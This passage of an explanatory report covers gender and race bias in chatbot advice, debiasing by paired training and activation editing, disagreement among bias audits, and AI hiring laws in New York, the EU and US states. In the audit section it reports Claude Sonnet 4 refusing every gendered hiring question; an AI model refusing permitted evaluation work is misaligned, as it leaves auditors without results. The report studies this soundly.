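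Hiding her gender also doesn't guarantee that a woman will get the same salary figure as a man. In tests by Geiger and colleagues, users who stated no pronouns got even lower figures than women did. Newer models may behave differently, but a user who hides her gender still gets the default answer, which may not be a good one.

### Training on matched pairs

Developers can also train a model to treat two groups alike. For *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, researchers at Meta created 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in gender (female or male) or race (Black or White). They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer. They judged that it should not in 1,737 pairs, such as requests for cooking instructions, and used these pairs for training in the main experiments.

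The Meta researchers first trained a small Qwen model on conversations that didn't mention people, which made it nearly neutral but not very helpful. Ordinary reinforcement learning then made it more helpful but widened the gaps between groups. OpenAI's names study, however, found fewer harmful stereotypes after reinforcement learning. The starting points may explain the difference, since OpenAI's models already produced stereotypes that training could remove, while the Meta researchers had made theirs as neutral as possible.

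The reward model, which scores answers during training, was part of the cause. It gave the same answer a higher score in 73.8% of comparisons when the prompt mentioned a man instead of a woman, and in 69.0% when it mentioned a White person instead of a Black one. A fixed bonus for men would not affect what the chatbot learns, because this kind of training compares only answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also gave slightly higher scores to answers written for the group named in the prompt, which trained the chatbot to give different groups different answers.

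The most successful remedy scores both groups' answers as replies to the same prompt, which removes the effect of the prompt. Suppose the model writes one set of answers for a female patient and another for a male patient. Software edits the man's answers, changing "he" to "she" and making similar replacements, and the reward model scores both sets as replies to the woman's prompt. If her answers average 6 points and his average 7, training pushes the two averages closer together. The method repeats this comparison with the man's prompt.

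The benefits carried over to tests outside the training set. Models trained with this method or one of three related ones showed less bias than the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, both on yes-or-no decisions about people and on questions where two groups should get equal treatment. But bias still grew under all four methods, though more slowly. The researchers also ran these tests only on the groups used in training, so the results don't show whether Hispanic or non-binary users would benefit.

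Some methods did well on simple tests but failed in ordinary writing. One trained the model to give each next word a similar probability under both prompts. It did well on forced-choice questions, but in longer answers the model still inserted phrases about the person's group, and the two answers became increasingly different. Another method averaged an answer's scores under the two prompts, and the resulting model added whole paragraphs of unrequested commentary on race or gender.

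Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, paired answers instead of prompts. One of their questions asks who often has difficulty repaying a loan, with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Training makes the stereotyped answer less likely and the other more likely, and penalises the squared difference between their probabilities. If the model gives "women" 70% and "men" 30%, the penalty is (0.7 − 0.3)² = 0.16. At 60% and 40%, it falls to 0.04. A second penalty keeps the model's answers to neutral prompts close to those of the original model.

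The researchers trained versions of Llama, Gemma and Phi this way, and the models also showed less bias on other standard tests. They then had the models predict people's credit, income and employment. In most settings, the predictions became fairer without a significant loss of accuracy. This is encouraging evidence that the benefits extend to decisions, though predicting someone's income from a table is very different from advising them what salary to ask for.

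Reducing one bias can also make a model worse in other ways. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) measured these side effects with a score that combines language ability with freedom from stereotypes. When the researchers targeted racial bias, the score fell by an average of 1.70 points on race and 3.20 on professions.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Someone with access to a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads, can try to neutralise the part that corresponds to gender or race. Karvonen and Marks did this in four steps:

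1. They ran the model on invented cases about women and men and averaged the activations for each group, separately for each layer of the model.
2. They subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, a pattern of changes that separates the two groups. They adjusted it for how much each number normally varies and scaled it to a length of 1.
3. They located the two groups' averages along this direction and took the midpoint as neutral.
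4. While the model read a résumé, they moved every activation to the neutral point along this direction and left the rest of it unchanged.

If **v** is an activation, **u** the direction and *b* the neutral point, the edited activation is

**v′** = **v** − (**v** · **u** − *b*) **u**

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, and the averages are (2, 5) for women and (4, 5) for men. The groups differ only in the first number, so the direction is (1, 0) and the neutral point is 3. An activation of (4.5, 7) becomes (3, 7). Real activations have thousands of numbers. The researchers applied the same procedure to race.

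They tested the edit on four open models in the realistic hiring prompts. The remaining gaps were typically below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when a candidate's college was the only sign of race, even though the researchers had found the direction using different cues. In tests where the models had shown no bias, the edit changed the share of candidates they accepted by at most 1.8 points.

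The cost in general ability, measured by the percentage of correct answers on the multiple-choice test MMLU, depended on the model:

| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2 | 69.5 | −3.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3 | 76.2 | −1.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7 | 75.2 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9 | 79.8 | −0.1 |

A simpler edit, which set the gender and race components to zero, made the Gemma 3 models stop giving valid answers. Karvonen and Marks also cite an earlier attempt by other researchers that roughly halved racial bias in two small models but worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

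Their own results are the best of any remedy described here, but they cover only hiring decisions, two races and two genders. The edit would also suppress gender where it matters, such as in a medical question. Users can't apply it to ChatGPT or Claude, because only the companies can change those models' activations.

*DSO* (2025) reports that existing methods of this kind reduced the average stereotype gap but often increased bias within individual occupations. For example, a model that always chose a man as both doctor and nurse would follow the stereotype for one job and reverse it for the other. These would cancel out, so its average would look neutral even though it never chose a woman.

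*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested edits meant to switch the gender signal in Llama 2 7B from one gender to the other. With three existing methods, the model favoured words for the new gender in 81% to 93% of cases. But new probes recovered the original gender 89% to 99% of the time, up from 78% before the edit. The paper's own method lowered this to 63%, but it also made probes 6.7 points less accurate at identifying the person's profession.

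### Removing bias or hiding it?

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had already warned in *Lipstick on a Pig* that debiasing can hide a bias without removing it. They studied word embeddings, which represent words as points in space. A popular method found the direction that separates "he" from "she" and removed it from words that should be neutral. Afterwards "nurse" was no closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

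To measure the gender bias that remained in debiased word embeddings, researchers used software to sort the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations into two clusters. The clusters matched the original associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. The researchers also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was 88.9% accurate after debiasing, compared with 98.3% before. A résumé-screening program that used the debiased embeddings could therefore still learn to favour men.

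Karvonen and Marks partly address this warning, because they measured hiring decisions as well as the direction they had edited. But a question they didn't test could still reveal bias that the edit didn't remove.

Remedies that only rewrite a model's finished text can also hide a difference from developers who check only one score. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree* (Islam, 2026), a model revised messages about climate change that other models had written for women and men and for different age groups. The revisions reduced the gap on a score based on assertive and commanding language but increased the overall differences in tone that two independent models detected.

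### Advice that counteracts stereotypes

Born and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could use personalisation to counteract stereotyped priorities. For example, when a woman asks what to negotiate for, it could draw her attention to equity and promotion. They propose this for future research and haven't tested it.

The objection to this remedy is that it would still treat a woman according to her group, a form of statistical discrimination that Born and colleagues themselves criticise. If a chatbot played down parental leave because the user is a woman, it would give worse advice to a woman who cares most about parental leave.

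Raising the salary a model recommends to women cancels the bias only if the developer knows the size of the gap for that model and question. If a model takes $3,000 off the figure because the user is a woman, adding $3,000 gives her the advice she would have received as a man. The four models in the second experiment by Born and colleagues had an average gap of $5,820. Adding that amount to every woman's figure would leave Claude's recommendation for women $10,095 below its recommendation for men, and Llama's $4,226 above.

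To avoid stereotyping users' priorities, a chatbot could show everyone the same list, including equity, relocation and parental leave, and ask what matters to them before ranking anything. This would add one question but wouldn't require using the person's gender.

### What a user can do now

No experiment described here tests a complete set of precautions, but the evidence supports some practical steps. Users can help by stating the facts that should determine the answer, such as their job, city, degree, experience and current pay, or their savings and debts for investment advice. The model then has fewer details to infer, and several studies found smaller gaps between groups when prompts contained more detail.

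A woman using a chatbot can leave out her name and gender when they aren't relevant, and delete them from the chatbot's memory or switch memory off. Writing "ignore that I'm a woman" is worse, because it tells the model her gender and relies on an instruction that often fails. For medical questions, she should include her sex and any possible pregnancy.

Asking the salary question several times, each in a new conversation, also helps. In the earlier example, where women's figures averaged $147,000 and men's $150,000, the highest of five answers to a woman would average about $158,600. Taking the highest answer can therefore raise her figure by more than the gap lowers it. She could also ask once as a man and use the higher figure as a starting point.

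A high figure may not be realistic, so she should compare it with published pay ranges for the job. For the other terms of the offer, she can ask for an unranked list of everything people in her position negotiate for and set the priorities herself.

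## Can audits and the law catch biased advice?

A user can't tell whether her chatbot treats women worse than its competitors do. Regulators and companies that buy chatbots increasingly use bias audits to answer such questions. Audits can show that a model is biased, but current tests can't reliably show which leading model is most biased. Laws on AI bias in employment mostly cover employers' decisions about applicants, not the advice applicants get from chatbots.

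### Ten tests of the same ten models

Researchers usually try a new bias test on their own choice of models, so it is hard to know whether two tests would agree. In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran ten tests on the same ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and Mistral Large. Each model answered 268 questions about gender and occupations, three times per question, with random word choice switched off.

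The researchers converted the results to a common scale. A positive score means the answers favoured men or followed a stereotype, and a negative score means they favoured women. The table shows the average of the models' scores, first ignoring their signs and then including them.

| Test | What the model does | Average size | Average with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describes invented people | 0.57 | +0.57 |
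| Hiring | Picks one of two equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 |
| BiasLab | Agrees or disagrees with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 |
| WinoBias | Works out whom a pronoun refers to | 0.27 | +0.27 |
| OpinionQA | Answers a survey about work | 0.19 | +0.19 |
| Reference Letters | Writes recommendations | 0.14 | −0.04 |
| BOLD | Writes freely, scored for positive or negative tone | 0.06 | −0.04 |
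| Discrim-Eval | Makes yes-or-no decisions about people | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| BBQ | Answers questions about unclear situations | Near zero | Not scored |
| BiasAsker | Compares two groups | Near zero | Not scored |

Guey and colleagues conclude that eight of the ten tests detected bias, because the confidence intervals for the average size of the bias excluded zero. This criterion is easy to meet because a size can't be negative, so random errors alone would produce an average above zero. The evidence is therefore weak for Reference Letters, BOLD and Discrim-Eval, whose signed averages are close to zero. It is much stronger for the top five tests in the table. In each of those, the bias had the same direction in at least 95% of the random samples that the researchers drew from the questions.

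### Perfect scores on famous tests

BBQ and BiasAsker are among the most widely cited bias tests, but nearly all current models now get nearly the same top score on both. A BBQ question describes a situation without enough information to answer, so the unbiased reply is "unknown". In BiasAsker, the neutral reply is that the two groups are equal. The typical model gave that reply 98% of the time. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, at 45%.

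A perfect score on a saturated test can give a false impression of fairness. GPT-5.2 scored 0.00 on both BBQ and BiasAsker but −0.62 on the hiring test, where it strongly favoured women. A developer could truthfully advertise the first two results and leave a buyer unaware of the third.

Saturated tests can still distinguish weaker models. When the researchers added six older or smaller models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.2 3B, differences between models accounted for 10.8% of the variation in BBQ scores, up from 0.5%.

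### Why couldn't the tests identify the worst model?

Mistral Large had the largest bias of the ten models on Marked Personas, BiasLab, Reference Letters and WinoBias, but no overall bias on the hiring test. A company choosing among these models would reject Mistral Large based on its WinoBias score but pick it based on the hiring test.

The researchers measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's *W*, which compares the spread of the models' average ranks with the spread they would have if every test ranked the models identically. It runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Across eight tests and nine models, *W* was 0.07. Random rankings would average about 0.12 and would agree at least this well 83% of the time (*p* = 0.83).

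The leading models might be too similar to rank. The six weaker models helped test this, because a good test should rank models more consistently when they differ more. To check each test's consistency, the researchers split its questions in half and compared the models' scores on the two halves, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Including the weaker models raised consistency from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas and from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab, so similarity between the leading models explains part of the problem.

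But the tests still ranked the models differently. *W* was 0.13 for all sixteen models and 0.11 for the six weaker ones alone, neither better than chance. Only two of the six tests used in this comparison rated the weaker models as more biased than the leading ones. Guey and colleagues conclude that the tests probably measure different kinds of bias. This is plausible but not certain, because they didn't give the weaker models the two most consistent tests, Hiring and WinoBias, and the main comparison was too small to rule out weak agreement.

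The small number of questions is another limit. Each test had between 12 and 40, so a few unusual questions could change a model's rank. A standard formula estimates how many times longer a test must be to raise its consistency from *r* to a target *t*:

*k* = *t*(1 − *r*) / [*r*(1 − *t*)]

For Marked Personas, raising *r* from 0.392 to 0.8 gives

*k* = (0.8 × 0.608) / (0.392 × 0.2) ≈ 6.2

The test has 40 questions and would need about 248. The hiring test would need about 38 instead of 12, and BiasLab about 1,000 instead of 32. These are rough estimates because the consistency scores are very uncertain. Adding questions would also only make each test more consistent with itself, so it wouldn't make the rankings from WinoBias and the hiring test match if the two measure different things.

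The researchers repeated the comparison for age and social class. The rankings for class again matched no better than chance. Those for age matched somewhat better (*W* = 0.32, *p* = 0.012), but this result covered only seven models and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded tests that barely distinguished between models.

### Forced choices and free text

The direction of the bias also depended on the test. Models favoured women when they had to pick a candidate or respond to BiasLab's statements, but followed stereotypes when they invented people or interpreted pronouns. Guey and colleagues attribute the difference to the form of the answer, arguing that models over-correct in forced choices but still follow stereotypes in free text. In the hiring test for social class, the models chose the working-class candidate over the one from an elite background in 273 of 278 decisions.

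The pattern has exceptions. Discrim-Eval also tests decisions, but its results showed no overall direction. OpinionQA restricts the model to a fixed scale, but the answers were still stereotyped. For age, results favoured younger candidates in the hiring test but leaned towards older people in BiasLab. The two tests whose results favoured women are also the least established, since the researchers developed BiasLab themselves and wrote the hiring test for this study. They rebuilt the other eight from published descriptions, so the original versions might give different results.

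Using the same scale for both results exaggerates the contrast between them, because they show different kinds of bias. A model that invents a male engineer and a female nurse follows a stereotype, but this doesn't favour men in the way that the hiring results favoured women.

Refusals also make it harder to give each model a single score. Claude Sonnet 4 declined every hiring question about gender, on the ground that names alone were no basis for a decision. That is arguably the right answer, but it left the model without a score. Counting refusals as zero bias would reward a model for not answering, so Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately.

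None of the ten tests asks a model to advise a user about pay.

### Why is advice harder to check than a decision?

An employer's decisions leave records that someone can compare. Suppose a screening tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men for interviews. The women's selection rate is 75% of the men's (0.30 / 0.40). The gap doesn't prove discrimination, because the applicants may differ in other ways, but it gives the employer or a regulator a reason to investigate.

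Born and colleagues point out that an employer usually has the data to compare what it offered women and men, while a candidate who asks a chatbot for advice can't see what it told an otherwise identical person of another gender. Each suggestion may also look reasonable by itself.

Comparing a chatbot's advice to a woman with its advice to a male colleague would not show whether it was biased, because individual answers vary by chance. Their questions would probably differ too, so the developer could attribute any gap in the advice to what they wrote.

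If a woman follows a chatbot's advice to ask for a lower salary and gets it, the employer's records show that it met her request in full. An investigator who looked only at the employer would find no sign that a chatbot had influenced the figure.

Experiments like those of Born and colleagues supply the missing comparison. They can show that a model tends to give women lower figures, but not that a particular woman got a lower figure because of her gender, so they are more useful for regulating a developer than for proving an individual complaint.

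### New York City's audit law

New York City requires bias audits, but only of tools used in employment decisions. Under Local Law 144, employers and employment agencies must have an automated tool audited before they use it and must notify the people it assesses, according to Crowell & Moring's *NYC Delays Enforcement of Automated Employment Decision Tools Law* (2022). Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to the trade publication CIO Dive.

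A company that used a general chatbot to rank applicants could fall under this law. The law does not protect a job seeker who asks the same chatbot what salary to request, because no employer or agency is using the chatbot to assess her.

Even for employers' tools, the city has enforced the law poorly. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city's own department had found one.

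### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including recruitment and decisions about pay or promotion. Companies that develop such systems will have to detect, prevent and correct bias that could lead to illegal discrimination. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for employment systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

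Whether the Act will apply to salary advice depends on what a system is intended to do. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May for consultation, classify tools that screen or rank candidates as high-risk. They exclude tools that help a candidate tailor a CV or find a suitable vacancy, because the candidate controls how they are used and the employer is not involved. The examples do not cover salary advice, but the same reasoning would exclude a tool made only to give it.

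A general chatbot is harder to classify because employers can also use it to screen applicants. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any purpose and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses. Ruling them out in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's marketing promotes them. ChatGPT could therefore count as high-risk. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to screen applicants may also take on a provider's duties, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes.

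High-risk status might help job seekers indirectly if it led a developer to reduce gender bias throughout the model. But the required checks would presumably focus on recruitment. A model that treats women and men equally in interview decisions can still give them unequal salary advice, as GPT-5.4-mini did.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. Advice outside the high-risk category can still be unlawful under other EU legislation.

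The amendment does make one kind of audit easier. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity and sexual orientation. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends an exception for bias detection to developers of AI systems that are not high-risk, when using such data is strictly necessary. A chatbot company could use this exception to check its chatbot's advice for racial bias, but the exception doesn't require it to.

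### State laws in Illinois, Colorado and Connecticut

Illinois has banned the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions since 1 January 2026 and requires employers to give notice that they use AI, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026). As in New York City, the rules apply to employers' use of AI, so they don't cover a candidate's private conversation with a chatbot.

Colorado went further in 2024 with a law that included a duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, signed in May 2026, drops that duty, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. It instead gives people rights to information, correction of their data and, in some cases, human review when automated tools influence important decisions about them. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a legal challenge by Elon Musk's xAI could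 delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

The new Colorado law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, exempts many chatbots. It doesn't cover technology that answers consumers' questions or makes recommendations in ordinary language, as long as the technology isn't marketed, configured or intended for use in important decisions about people and its usage policy prohibits such use. A chatbot that advises job seekers could easily meet both conditions. A usage policy therefore matters more in Colorado than under the EU's draft guidelines, where it can't outweigh marketing that promotes high-risk uses.

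People in Colorado also can't sue a company for breaking this law. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, an article from the privacy advocacy group EPIC.

Connecticut's new law, Senate Bill 5, covers technology whose output is a substantial factor in an employment-related decision, the legal news site Mondaq reports. A chatbot's salary suggestion could influence what a woman asks for, but the law's duties are aimed at employers that use such technology. They apply to systems deployed from 1 October 2027 (Holland & Knight, 2026). According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, an employer can't defend against a discrimination claim by blaming the software, and applicants can still sue over discriminatory hiring under the state's older employment law. The law also regulates companion chatbots, which the Future of Privacy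 Forum's *SB 5 in Five* lists separately from employment tools.

### Federal law on unintended discrimination

A chatbot can disadvantage women without anyone at the company intending it. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers unintended discrimination at work, known as "disparate impact". An employer can be liable for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes women or a racial group, unless the job justifies the practice.

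In April 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that told federal agencies to give low priority to disparate-impact cases, in which a seemingly neutral practice disadvantages one group more than others. An executive order can't repeal a statute, so workers can still bring these claims themselves, but they can rely less on the government to investigate. Government investigations matter most for hiring software, because a single applicant rarely has the data to show how a tool treated everyone else.

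The order changes less for chatbot advice, which Title VII probably didn't cover anyway. The statute applies to employers, employment agencies and unions. A company whose chatbot suggests a salary to a member of the public isn't acting as that person's employer, and would be hard to classify as an employment agency.
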